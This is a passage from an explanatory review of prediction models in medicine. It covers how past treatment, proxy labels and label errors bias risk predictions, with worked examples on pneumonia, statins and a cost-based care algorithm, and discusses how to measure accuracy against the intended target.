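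|---|---|---|
| Consistency | If A = 0, then Y = Y(0) | "Ward" covers several different kinds of care |
| Ignorability | Y(0) is independent of A, given X | Doctors choose patients for intensive care partly by something the records leave out |
| Overlap | P(A = 0 \| X = x) > 0 for every x that occurs | Doctors never keep severe cases on the ward |

Consistency means that the ward patients' outcomes show what "ward care" does. Suppose nurses checked half of the severe ward patients every hour and the rest twice a day. The 32% would then come from a mixture of two treatments, and a hospital that offers only one of them should expect a different figure. Consistency also fails if one patient's treatment affects another's outcome. The ward in the example looked after 100 asthmatic patients, and its nurses could not give 1,000 the same attention. The 20% is therefore a reasonable guide for a doctor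 deciding about one patient, but not for a manager who wants to close the intensive care unit.

Ignorability fails when the data omit severity. In this example, the error makes the ward look too safe. But if doctors also keep frail, dying patients on the ward because intensive care would not help them, the ward patients may be sicker than average, which would make the estimated risk too high. An analyst who doesn't know how doctors decide where to treat patients cannot be sure of the direction of the error.

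Recording more features usually helps, as long as they describe the patient before the treatment decision. Adjusting for oxygen levels on the second day would hide part of the effect of intensive care, which works partly by raising them. Adjusting for something that both treatment and outcome affect, such as length of stay, can create a spurious association between the two.

When overlap fails completely, the ward has no severe patients. Weighting then gives 8%, the figure for mild cases alone. A regression will still produce a number for severe cases by extrapolating from mild ones, without any warning. The estimate is also unstable when overlap nearly fails. If the ward had kept two severe patients, each would have had a weight of 250, and a single death would have moved the estimate by 25 percentage points.

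An analyst can check overlap, unlike ignorability, by counting how many patients of each kind received each treatment. If no patients of some kind received a treatment because the hospital's doctors follow a fixed rule, more data from that hospital won't help. The best response is often to narrow the target to patients for whom doctors might choose either treatment. If no doctor would treat a severe case on the ward, nobody needs to estimate the risk of doing so. But sometimes doctors do choose between two treatments and the data cover only one. All 14,199 patients in the main pneumonia dataset were in hospital, so no statistical method could have estimated their risk at home from those records alone.

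### Treatment that starts after the prediction

The pneumonia example has one treatment decision, made on arrival. Predicting heart disease over ten years is harder, because many people start statins years after the prediction is made (treatment drop-in). Doctors prescribe a statin if measured cholesterol is high. The drug lowers cholesterol, and the next measurement affects what doctors prescribe.

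Simple corrections for statin use fail in less obvious ways. If the analyst drops everyone who ever starts a statin, those left are mostly people whose cholesterol and blood pressure stayed healthy, so the model underestimates the untreated risk. Ending each person's follow-up when they start a statin causes the same problem, unless the decision to start depended only on what doctors knew when follow-up began. Adjusting for later cholesterol would hide part of the drug's benefit and make the model useless in practice, since nobody knows a patient's future cholesterol.

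Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*, recommend a method that repeats the weighting at each review:

1. For each year, estimate the patient's chance of having the treatment they in fact had, given past treatment and everything on record up to then.
2. Estimate the same chance from past treatment and the features at the start only.
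3. Divide the result of step 2 by the result of step 1, and multiply these ratios over all the years to get the patient's weight.
4. Using the weights, fit a model that predicts the outcome from the starting features and each year's treatment.
5. For a new patient, enter the starting features and set treatment to zero in every year.

In symbols, with X₀ for the starting features and Xₖ for those in year k, the weight is

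w = ∏ₖ P(Aₖ | past treatment, X₀) / P(Aₖ | past treatment, X₀, …, Xₖ)

Suppose 10% of people with the same starting features begin a statin in the first year. The rate is 40% among the one in seven whose cholesterol has risen sharply and 5% among the rest. An untreated person gets a weight of 0.90/0.60, or 1.5, if their cholesterol rose sharply, and 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, if it did not. These weights restore people with rising cholesterol to their original one-in-seven share among the untreated.

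The 2018 paper tested this on simulated patients, for whom the true untreated risk is known. Each dataset had 10,000 patients, with one risk factor and one treatment, both recorded at two times. Treatment halved the odds of a bad outcome each time, and patients at higher risk were more likely to receive it. Half of the patients were on treatment at each time. The team then asked how many patients a doctor would treat under a rule of treating anyone with an untreated risk above 40%.

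| Model | Share of patients above 40% |
|---|---|
| Ignores treatment | 2.9% |
| Fitted to patients untreated at the start | 14.9% |
| Includes treatment at the start | 15.1% |
| Marginal structural model | 29.2% |

These figures are for a version of the simulation in which treatment did not change the later risk factor. The marginal structural model predicted the untreated risk accurately, while the other models would have left about half or more of the eligible patients untreated. The other models' bias was smaller when only 20% of patients were on treatment. The simulation contained no hidden causes of treatment, so it shows how well the method works when ignorability holds but does not measure how often it holds in hospitals.

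Sperrin, Martin and colleagues also tried the method on 2,974,812 patients in England, 5.7% of whom started a statin during follow-up. An ordinary model put 22.6% of them above a ten-year risk of 10%, and the marginal structural model put 26.2% above it. Treatment drop-in probably doesn't explain all of this difference, because only the marginal structural model used weights to allow for people who left the database. That model estimated that statins cut the odds of heart disease or stroke by about 10%, much less than trials have found. This suggests that its weights did not fully correct for doctors giving statins to people at higher risk.

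Alternatively, the g-formula extends standardisation to treatment over time. Zugna and colleagues used it to simulate their prostate-cancer patients. They estimated the monthly chances of spread and of death from other causes, given a man's features and whether he had had surgery, then simulated five years month by month without surgery. The g-formula avoids extreme weights but requires a good model of how the disease develops.

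### Borrowing the effect of treatment from trials

If a randomised trial has measured how well a treatment works, the analyst can use its result without knowing how ill each patient was. Suppose a trial showed that intensive care cuts the risk of death by 75%. The 46.8 deaths in intensive care are then a quarter of the 187.2 that would have happened on the ward. Adding the 12.8 deaths that did happen there gives 200 in 1,000, which is the correct rate of 20%.

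The largest published test of this idea for statins alone is *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment* (Xu, Arnold and colleagues, 2021). It used English primary care records from between 2004 and 2017 for 1,678,727 people aged 40 to 85 who had no cardiovascular disease and were not taking statins at the start. During a median follow-up of 8.9 years, 237,806 of them started a statin and 103,163 developed cardiovascular disease.

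The team fitted a separate model for each sex at each year of age. From the day a person started a statin, the model multiplied their risk at any moment by 0.75, to match the 25% reduction found in trials. The team estimated the weights on blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and the other features from the data. To predict the risk without statins, they left out the 0.75 multiplier.

| | Ignoring later statins | Allowing for them |
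|---|---|---|
| Mean ten-year risk, men aged 65 | 17.3% | 18.5% |
| Mean ten-year risk, women aged 65 | 9.9% | 10.4% |
| Men above the 10% treatment threshold | 55.6% | 57.1% |
| Women above the 10% treatment threshold | 33.5% | 34.8% |

The correction changed few decisions. Among 3,465 men aged 60 whose ten-year outcome was known or could be calculated, it moved 117 (3.4%) above the threshold. It moved none at age 70, because every man was already above it. The correction was largest between the ages of 60 and 70, when most men already qualify for a statin. Xu and colleagues expect it to matter more in groups where more people start statins or the risk is higher, such as people with diabetes.

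An analyst who borrows an effect from a trial doesn't need ignorability or overlap to estimate it, as Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia explain in their commentary on the study, but the trial's result has to apply to the people in the records. The English records show who received a prescription but not who took the pills. If many people stopped taking them, the average effect was smaller than 25%, and the true gap between the two columns was also smaller. The model also assumed the same percentage reduction for everyone and treated the 25% as exact.

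Odds ratios raise a more technical problem. Suppose a drug cuts everyone's odds of a heart attack by 75%, and half of the people have an untreated risk of 20% and half a risk of 80%. Their risks fall to about 6% and 50%. The risk for the whole group falls from 50% to 28%, so the group's odds fall by only 61%. Trials often report the 61%, but the 75% should be used in a model that already includes the features that distinguish the two halves. Hazard ratios, which compare the rate of events at each moment, have a similar problem.

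The 2026 study also found an error that appears when doctors use such a model more than once for the same patient. With a drug effect taken from trials, the model correctly predicted a lower risk for Jane with blood-pressure drugs (12.79%) than without them (17.25%). If she starts the drugs and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120, the same model predicts 11.05% with the drugs and 14.96% without them. The benefit is counted twice, once through the drug and once through the lower blood pressure. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues fix this by using her blood pressure from before she started the drugs, so the prediction is the same at both visits (13.01% with the drugs and 17.54% without). The fix requires an earlier reading, which 37% of the women already on these drugs did not have.

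Most researchers who compare the approaches prefer to take treatment effects from trials when trials exist. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2021) recommends this after reviewing 13 studies, ten of which used only observational data. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) also treats trial data as the ideal for intensive care, with adjusted observational data as a substitute. But many treatments have not been tested in the trials this would require. The pneumonia researchers had no trial estimate to use because they thought it would be unethical to send patients home at random.

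### Why the bias was small for statins

Suppose a treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion, r. Let s be the share of the deaths expected without treatment that would have been among the people who received it. Then

recorded risk = untreated risk × (1 − r × s)

The share s is larger when doctors treat more people and when they choose the people at highest risk. If they sent a random 100 of the 1,000 asthmatic patients to intensive care, s would be 10%. If they sent 100 severe cases, s would be 16%, because those patients would have had 32 of the 200 deaths.

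For men aged 65 in the statin study, the two risks and the 25% effect imply that s was about 26%. Here s covers only the heart attacks and strokes that would have happened after a man had started a statin.

| | Statins, men aged 65 | Intensive care, invented asthmatic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated risk | 18.5% | 20% |
| Reduction from treatment, r | 25% | 75% |
| Share of expected events among the treated, s | about 26% | 94% |
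| Risk with treatment ignored | 17.3% | 6.0% |

If a treatment cuts risk by a quarter, the observed risk can be at most a quarter lower than the untreated risk, however many people take it. In the example, intensive care can make the observed risk three quarters lower. Patients also start statins gradually, so much of the ten years passes before the drugs have any effect, whereas patients with pneumonia go to intensive care almost at once.

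The pneumonia figures are invented, however, and the size of the bias in the real data is unknown.

A quick calculation with r and s can save a lot of work. Pate, van Staa and Emsley (2020), in *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions*, studied 3.9 million people in England, of whom only 1–2% started statins each year. They fitted a marginal structural model and concluded that they might have been able to rule out a large effect on the predictions from the low rate of starting statins alone. Among the more recent patients, the average predicted five-year risk for men was 1.94% with the model and 1.91% without it.

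The same study found a much larger error in the opposite direction. Heart disease and stroke became less common during the study period, and adjusting for this lowered the average prediction by about a third. For a tool like this one, old data may well be a bigger problem than later statin use.

### Visible and hidden errors

Anyone can check an ordinary model's predictions against next year's records, but a corrected model predicts outcomes under care that patients did not receive, which nobody will observe. Its predictions are right only if certain assumptions hold. A fair objection is that the correction replaces an error that can be checked against records with one that can't.

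When Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues checked one of their models by weighting, a few patients had enormous weights and the estimated treatment effects were reversed, even with data on four million people. They attribute this to poor overlap and to causes of treatment missing from the records. Confidence intervals don't reveal such problems. The intervals around Zugna and colleagues' results are narrow partly because they were calculated as if the simulation without surgery were correct. The estimated effect of surgery underlying that simulation ranged from a 68% reduction in the rate of spread to a 29% increase.

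Some critics doubt that the corrections are needed so widely. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, think it an overstatement to call every prediction model without a causal basis useless or even harmful. They argue that such models are meant to estimate how likely an outcome is, not what would happen if someone intervened. This is a good reason to use the models for forecasting, but not for deciding on treatment. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia reply to sceptics that doctors already treat ordinary predictions as estimates of the risk without treatment.

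A doctor who does this also makes an untestable assumption. If the doctor reads the 6% in the example as the risk on the ward, they assume that intensive care made no difference to the patients who went there, which is far less plausible than the assumptions behind any of the corrections. If intensive care never killed anyone who would have survived on the ward, the ward risk is at least 6%.

Sensitivity analysis makes the hidden error easier to discuss. Suppose the analyst has no record of severity and knows only that 12.8% of the ward patients died. The analyst doesn't know how the 900 intensive-care patients would have fared on the ward, but can try several values for their risk of death there relative to that of the ward patients.

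| Risk of the intensive-care patients, relative to the ward patients | Estimated ward risk for all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.75 times | 9.9% |
| The same | 12.8% |
| 1.5 times | 18.6% |
| 2 times | 24.3% |

The true ratio in the example is 1.6, but the analyst cannot know this. Suppose the hospital sends patients to intensive care if their risk of dying on the ward is above 10%. The decision would then change only if doctors had been choosing patients about a quarter less likely to die than those they left on the ward. The doctors can judge whether that is believable, and it probably isn't. With a threshold of 15%, the decision changes at a ratio of about 1.2, so the hospital would need to find out how ill the patients were.

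The same approach works for a borrowed effect. If the reduction from statins were 20% or 30% instead of 25%, the estimate for men aged 65 would be roughly 18.2% or 18.8% instead of 18.5%. In the pneumonia example, where the true reduction is 75%, an analyst who assumed 60% would estimate a ward risk of 13.0%, and one who assumed 80% would estimate 24.7%. A strong treatment given to most patients creates a large bias and makes the correction very sensitive to its assumptions.

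A sensitivity analysis can also look more reassuring than it should. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues recalculated their test outcomes with larger and smaller treatment effects and found that the models' overall performance barely changed. But only 7–8% of participants were taking blood-pressure drugs at the start, and fewer were taking statins, so an error in the assumed effects would barely change an average over everyone. Differences did appear among the people on treatment, mainly those with the highest predicted risks. An analyst should therefore report results separately for the groups that doctors treat most often.

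## Sorting errors that occur together: health cost as a measure of need

Corrections for treatment usually assume that the records contain the right outcome, correctly recorded, but real datasets often have several errors at once. The best-known example is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its label measured cost, but the health systems wanted to know about illness, and the extra care could also change the label for the patients who received it.

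### An algorithm that predicted cost

Many health systems in the United States run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find suitable patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

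Obermeyer and colleagues used data from a large academic hospital on 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The algorithm took a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, and predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of this score for the programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolment.

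At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe anaemia than White patients with the same score.

Yet the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. An auditor who compared predictions with labels would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers to care, such as transport, child care, discrimination and distrust of doctors.

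Doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores. Chance could easily explain the difference.

### Changing the label

The team then trained three new models on the same features, each with a different label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

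| Label | Share who are Black | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

All three models look reasonable by the usual measures, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles between the first row and the last.

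The study's most quoted figure is larger and comes from a simulation, in which the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaced White patients above that threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The result does not forecast the effect of a new label, because the simulation used the patients' actual health, which is not available to any model in advance, and never moved up sicker White patients from below the threshold.

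The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Some of that reduction was to be expected, because the new label included health and the researchers also used health to measure the remaining bias. Still, the developers changed only the label and kept the same features and training process.

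A hospital that has only cost labels can reduce the error by leaving out some features. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compares two models trained to predict cost, using the synthetic version of their hospital data that Obermeyer's team released. One model used 150 features, including past costs, age, sex and race. The other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

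Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one has cost more to treat in the past because she lives near a hospital. She will probably cost more next year too, so past cost helps predict future cost, but she isn't sicker. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, dropping a feature improves predictions of the true outcome. The main condition is that, among patients who are otherwise alike, the feature is associated with a higher label but not with a higher true outcome.

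### Sorting the errors

Several errors could affect such an algorithm, and each needs a different remedy. The duplicate claims and missing bills in this table are hypothetical.

| What goes wrong | Error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Some claims are in the data twice | Data acquisition error | Remove the duplicates |
| The label should cover all costs but omits bills that patients paid themselves | Label bias | Add those bills |
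| Cost stands in for illness | Proxy bias | Choose a label that measures illness |
| The programme improves the health of the people in it | Target specification bias | Estimate their health without the programme |

Changing the label can also introduce a new error. A count of chronic conditions depends partly on diagnoses, and someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes. If Black patients have less access to care, the new label probably understates their illness too, though less than cost does.

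Tal calls target specification bias a broader category than proxy bias because it can remain even when the label and the target are the same kind of thing. For instance, a team might use how ill patients were to estimate how ill they would have been under different care. He concludes that choosing better labels cannot completely solve the problem.

Suppose, for example, that 100 patients have severe diabetes, and half would have a serious flare-up next year without the programme. The hospital enrols 60 of them, which halves their risk. The records then show 35 flare-ups, 20 among the 40 patients not enrolled and 15 among the 60 enrolled. Another 100 patients have heart failure and a 40% risk of a flare-up. None enrol, so the records show 40 flare-ups. A model trained on flare-ups, a much better label than cost, would rank the patients with heart failure above those with diabetes for places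 in the programme, although the patients with diabetes have the higher risk without it (50% against 40%).

At the hospital in the study, this effect was probably small on average. Enrolled patients made up 1.3% of the sample and had 3.3% of the active chronic conditions. Even if the programme had halved their conditions, the sample's total would have been only about 3% higher without it. Obermeyer and colleagues also report checks that ruled out a large effect of the programme on the study's health measures. But the effect could be larger among high scorers, whose ranking decides who gets a place. If every enrolled patient had been in the top 3% of scores, the programme would have covered 43% of that group.

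Health systems also assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme, because working out who would benefit most is a harder, causal problem, as Obermeyer and colleagues point out.

### Error rates inside and outside the programme

In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) used the released data to compare how well cost measures need for patients inside and outside the programme. They split both cost and the number of active chronic conditions, their measure of need, at the 55th percentile. A false positive is a patient with high costs but not high need, and a false negative is the reverse.

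| Patients | Number | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48,784 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Not enrolled | 48,332 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Enrolled | 452 | 0.64 | 0.13 |

Cost is a poor measure of need even for patients in general. Its error rates are not much better than those of a label given at random to 45% of patients, which would have a false positive rate of 0.45 and a false negative rate of 0.55.

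For enrolled patients, cost overstates need far more often and misses it far less often. Guerdan and colleagues say this is consistent with closer medical supervision, which leads to more spending on the same illnesses. Because of this difference, correcting enrolled patients' labels with the overall error rates can give impossible results. If 70% of enrolled patients have high need, about 80% will have high costs, but the usual misclassification formula would use that 80% to estimate that 172% have high need.

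But the figures don't show that the programme caused the difference. The hospital chose patients partly by predicted cost, and a group chosen that way will include many expensive patients, ill or not, even if the programme does nothing. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that enrolment was not random, that unmeasured differences between the patients could explain the result, and that chronic conditions are an imperfect measure of need. Comparing enrolled and unenrolled patients with similar risk scores would be a fairer test of the programme's effect.

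### Correcting for treatment and label errors together

The same paper proposes a method that corrects for treatment and label errors at once. As before, a is the false positive rate and b the false negative rate, but each treatment now has its own pair. To predict the risk without treatment, an analyst would:

1. Estimate a and b for untreated patients.
2. Estimate each patient's chance of staying untreated, given their features.
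3. Fit the model to the untreated patients only, with more weight on those who were unlikely to stay untreated, as in inverse probability weighting.
4. During the fitting, use a penalty for wrong predictions that allows for wrong labels.

That penalty is called a surrogate loss. Let L₁ be the ordinary penalty for a prediction if the patient has the outcome, and L₀ the penalty if the patient does not. The surrogate loss is

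for a patient with label 1: [(1 − a) × L₁ − b × L₀] / (1 − a − b)

for a patient with label 0: [(1 − b) × L₀ − a × L₁] / (1 − a − b)

On average, the surrogate loss equals the penalty the model would have received with correct labels. Take 100 ill patients and 100 healthy ones, and suppose the labels miss 40% of the ill (b = 0.4) but are right about all the healthy (a = 0). The data then contain 60 patients labelled ill and 140 labelled healthy. The surrogate loss counts each patient labelled ill as 1.67 ill patients and minus 0.67 healthy ones. This restores the correct totals of 100 ill patients (60 × 1.67) and 100 healthy ones (140 − 60 × 0.67), even though nobody knows which 40 labels are wrong.

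The method requires consistency, ignorability, overlap, and error rates that are the same for all patients who received the same treatment. The last condition fails for the cost algorithm, because cost understates need more for Black patients than for White patients. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding methods that use separate error rates for each group. Without this addition, their correction would not remove the racial bias.

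### A test on simulated patients

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients, for whom they knew the outcome both with and without treatment. Each patient had one feature, and as it increased, the chance of treatment rose from 15% to 85%. The models predicted whether a patient would have the outcome without treatment. The team added errors to the labels of untreated patients only. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions after training on 60,000 patients.

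| Model | a = 0, b = 0.4 | a = 0.1, b = 0.3 | a = 0.2, b = 0.2 | a = 0.3, b = 0.1 | a = 0.4, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores treatment and label errors | 54 | 53 | 55 | 56 | 47 |
| Has perfect labels but ignores treatment | 62 | 61 | 60 | 61 | 61 |
| Models treatment but ignores label errors | 51 | 68 | 75 | 68 | 62 |
| Corrects both, with estimated error rates | 69 | 66 | 67 | 68 | 65 |
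| Corrects both, with known error rates | 74 | 73 | 73 | 74 | 75 |
| Learns from the true untreated outcomes | 77 | 77 | 77 | 77 | 77 |

A model trained on perfect labels still made errors if it ignored treatment, because it learned a mixture of the treated and untreated risks. A model that accounted for treatment made errors when the labels missed 40% of cases. The recorded risk was then only 60% of the true risk, so the model predicted the outcome only for patients whose true risk reached 83%. Its accuracy fell to 51%, lower than that of the model that ignored both problems.

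When false positives and false negatives were equally common, the model that handled only treatment scored 75%, slightly above the joint correction. Such errors pull every predicted risk towards 50% but leave it on the same side of 50%, so the yes-or-no predictions don't change. The predicted risks are still wrong, however. A patient with no risk gets a prediction of 20%, so a doctor who treats everyone above 10% would treat every patient. The model's good score therefore depends on scoring yes-or-no predictions with a threshold of 50%.

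The joint correction lost between 5 and 10 percentage points when the team had to estimate the error rates. When all the label errors were in one direction, it still clearly beat the model that handled only treatment. In the other three settings, it did about as well as that model or worse.

The team estimated the rates from the data by assuming that some patients had no risk of the outcome and others were certain to have it. Positive labels among the no-risk patients must be errors, so their share gives a. The share of negative labels among the patients certain to have the outcome gives b. Both assumptions were true in the simulation, but using the estimated rates still made the results this much worse.

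With real patients, the assumptions may be false. Guerdan and colleagues also used data from a lottery in Oregon that gave people the chance to enrol in public health insurance, and again added label errors themselves. Among people who did not win, the highest predicted risk of a new chronic condition was about 85%. An analyst who assumed that someone in the data had a risk of 100% would conclude that the labels missed 15% of cases, even if they missed none. Corrections that relied on this assumption did badly, but one that used the known overall rate and the patients at almost no risk did well. A hospital would do better still by measuring the error rates directly, in separate samples of treated and untreated patients.

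### Different names for the same errors

Researchers use different terms for these problems, and can mean different things by the same term. The table compares Tal's terms with the five sources of "target variable bias" that Guerdan and colleagues list in *Ground(less) Truth*. It also compares them with Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' use of "label bias" for any systematic error in measuring the outcome.

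| Example | Tal's scheme | Target variable bias | Wide use of "label bias" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinic often fails to send in positive results | Data acquisition error | Outcome measurement error | Label bias |
| A test misses a disease more often in women | Label bias | Outcome measurement error | Label bias |
| Cost stands in for illness | Proxy bias | Outcome measurement error | Label bias |
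| The programme prevents flare-ups | Target specification bias | Intervention effects | No separate term |
| Only patients whom doctors tested have a diagnosis | Label bias | Selective labels | No separate term |
| Doctors rarely enrol one group, so the data contain few such patients in the programme | Label bias if the sample is meant to represent them | Selection bias | No separate term |
| Doctors choose patients for reasons missing from the records | No separate term | Confounding | No separate term |

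Tal's scheme helps an auditor decide what to check. The five sources are more useful to someone choosing a statistical correction, because they distinguish problems that Tal mostly treats together. But "outcome measurement error" covers a lost test result, an inaccurate test and a badly chosen label, which need different fixes.

The broad use of "label bias" has the same drawback. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, apply the term to survey data that record whether a doctor has diagnosed diabetes, when the aim is to predict who has it. They model the severity of each person's diabetes as a hidden quantity and assume that people without insurance need worse symptoms before they get a diagnosis. How much worse can't be estimated from the data, so that figure has to come from other research.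 In Tal's terms this is ordinary label bias, which blood tests on a sample of people would help to measure, whereas the cost algorithm needed a different label altogether.

The differences in terms can also make Obermeyer and colleagues seem to disagree with Tal when they don't. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable", while Tal holds that better labels cannot completely remove target specification bias. Obermeyer's team meant errors from choosing the wrong label, and Tal agrees that a better choice can fix those. He also accepts that one could call every label a proxy, but argues that this would obscure the problems specific to labels like cost and the remedies for those problems.

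### Confounding and construct validity

Target specification bias can occur without confounding, although a statistician might equate the two and Tal calls the link between patients' features and their treatment a "confounding factor". In epidemiology, confounding usually means that something influences both who gets a treatment and how they fare, which distorts comparisons between treated and untreated patients. If doctors in the invented pneumonia cohort had chosen patients for intensive care by tossing a coin, there would be no confounding, but the recorded death rate would still be lower than the risk of death on the ward. Confounding becomes a problem when an analyst tries to close that gap by using the ward patients to estimate the risk for everyone else.

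The critics are largely right that a model with target specification bias is more accurately described as estimating the wrong estimand. The four different risks for the Dutch dialysis patients illustrate this without Tal's term. His contribution is to place the problem alongside the familiar label errors, because a team that has cleaned its records and checked its tests might otherwise think it had finished.

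Social scientists also call this problem poor construct validity, meaning that a measure does not capture what it is supposed to. The term fits the cost algorithm well. It fits the pneumonia deaths only if the intended target is "death on the ward", since death itself is recorded accurately.

The usual validity checks can also miss the effect of treatment. Guerdan and colleagues recommend training a model on one outcome and testing it on related ones. Obermeyer's team found the racial bias this way, by comparing scores based on cost with patients' health. In the pneumonia cohort, testing the model against complications would reveal little, because intensive care presumably prevents those too.

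Target specification bias is therefore one kind of poor validity. It deserves its own name because a better measure doesn't correct it when the cause is past treatment. The same reasoning counts against Tal's decision to include proxy bias in the category, since a better label can correct proxy bias. An auditor who reports target specification bias should say whether the label measures the wrong thing or reflects the effects of past treatment.

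### Could the intended label be counterfactual?

The boundary with label bias is harder to defend. Suppose a team defines the intended label as whether a patient would have died on the ward. If intensive care saved an asthmatic patient who would have died there, the label "survived" is wrong, and the error counts as label bias. In the pneumonia cohort, 200 of the 1,000 asthmatic patients would have died on the ward, but only 65 died. If everyone who died in intensive care would also have died on the ward, the labels miss 135 of the 200 deaths, a false negative rate of 67.5%. Using that rate in the misclassification formula corrects the recorded death rate from 6.5% to 20%.

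Tal answers that labels are data about the actual world, because no method can directly collect data about a counterfactual one. This definition reflects a real difference in what people can check. A team can find a test's false negative rate by giving some patients a better test. No such test exists for deaths that intensive care prevented, so the 67.5% has to come from a trial or causal assumptions.

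The error rate also depends on how doctors assign treatment. It is 7% for the patients without asthma, few of whom went to intensive care. For the asthmatic patients, it would fall to 37.5% if doctors sent half of them to intensive care instead of 90%. A team that calls the problem label bias still has to do all of the causal analysis, and the name may lead it to reuse the error rate in a hospital where doctors make different choices.

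The objection does succeed for the skin-cancer example, because an accurate biopsy today would supply the diagnosis that the doctor wants. One way to tell such cases apart is to ask whether the imagined change would alter what happens to the patient or only what doctors know. A blood test can reveal undiagnosed diabetes, but not a flare-up that the care programme prevented.

New data can sometimes close the gap even when the imagined change would alter what happens to the patient. If a hospital had too few places in its programme and filled them by lottery, the later health of the patients who lost would show what happens without the programme, so their labels would match the target variable. Tal's claim that better labels cannot remove the bias therefore applies to records of care that patients have already received. He notes that collecting the missing data may be unethical, as it would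 be if doctors withheld special treatment from asthmatic patients with pneumonia. A lottery for scarce places is easier to defend, and Oregon has used one for health insurance.

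## Measuring and reporting accuracy against the target variable

A hospital can train a model on the right target and then reject it because the usual test compares predictions with labels rather than with the target itself. Tal calls this the label-matching conception of accuracy, under which a model is perfectly accurate only if its predictions match every label. The AUC also measures accuracy against the labels, but in a more elaborate way.

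In the invented cohort of 2,000 pneumonia patients, the wrong model scores better on this test. The table compares a model that fits the labels with one that gives each group's risk of death on the ward, which is what the doctors want to know. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better.

| | Model that fits the labels | Model of the ward risk |
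|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk with asthma | 6.5% | 20% |
| Predicted risk without asthma | 9.3% | 10% |
| AUC, judged by the labels | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| AUC, if everyone stayed on the ward | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Brier score, judged by the labels | 0.073 | 0.082 |
| Brier score, if everyone stayed on the ward | 0.134 | 0.125 |

The first model performs better on both measures when tested against the labels, and the second ranks patients worse than guessing. These results reverse when the models are tested against what would happen on the ward, where the second model performs better on both measures. All the AUCs are close to 0.5 because asthma is the only feature. A hospital that relied on the test set would choose the first model and report an AUC of 0.55, although the model's AUC for this decision is 0.40.

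Tal still accepts label matching for checking whether a model has overfitted, meaning it has learned quirks of the training data, and for low-stakes decisions such as recommending products to shoppers. Label matching is also the right measure when the actual outcome is the target, as in forecasting demand for beds.

### What metrologists do with imperfect clocks

Tal's alternative comes from the way physicists keep time. The second is officially defined as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a particular transition in a caesium-133 atom. The atom must be free of gravitational fields, magnetic fields, heat radiation and contact with other atoms. No laboratory has such an atom. More than a dozen laboratory clocks approximate it, each ticking at a slightly different rate, and metrologists treat none of them as exactly right.

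Metrologists model each caesium clock in detail to estimate how far its conditions shift its rate from the defined one. For example, to correct for the atoms' effect on one another, they vary the density of the caesium and extrapolate the frequency to zero density. They include the uncertainty in that estimate in the clock's stated uncertainty. When they calibrate an ordinary clock against one of these standards, they also account for the standard's own bias and uncertainty, since its errors would otherwise carry over to the ordinary clock.

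Medical labels approximate the target variable, much as a laboratory clock approximates the definition of the second. Tal wants developers to report a tool's accuracy relative to the target variable, with a margin of uncertainty for the unknown error.

The zero-density method has a close medical counterpart. Suppose three hospitals have similar asthmatic patients but send 90%, 50% and 10% of them to intensive care. With the risks in the invented cohort, their death rates would be 6.5%, 12.5% and 18.5%. Extending a straight line through these points to an intensive care rate of zero gives a death rate of 20%, which is the correct risk for patients on the ward.

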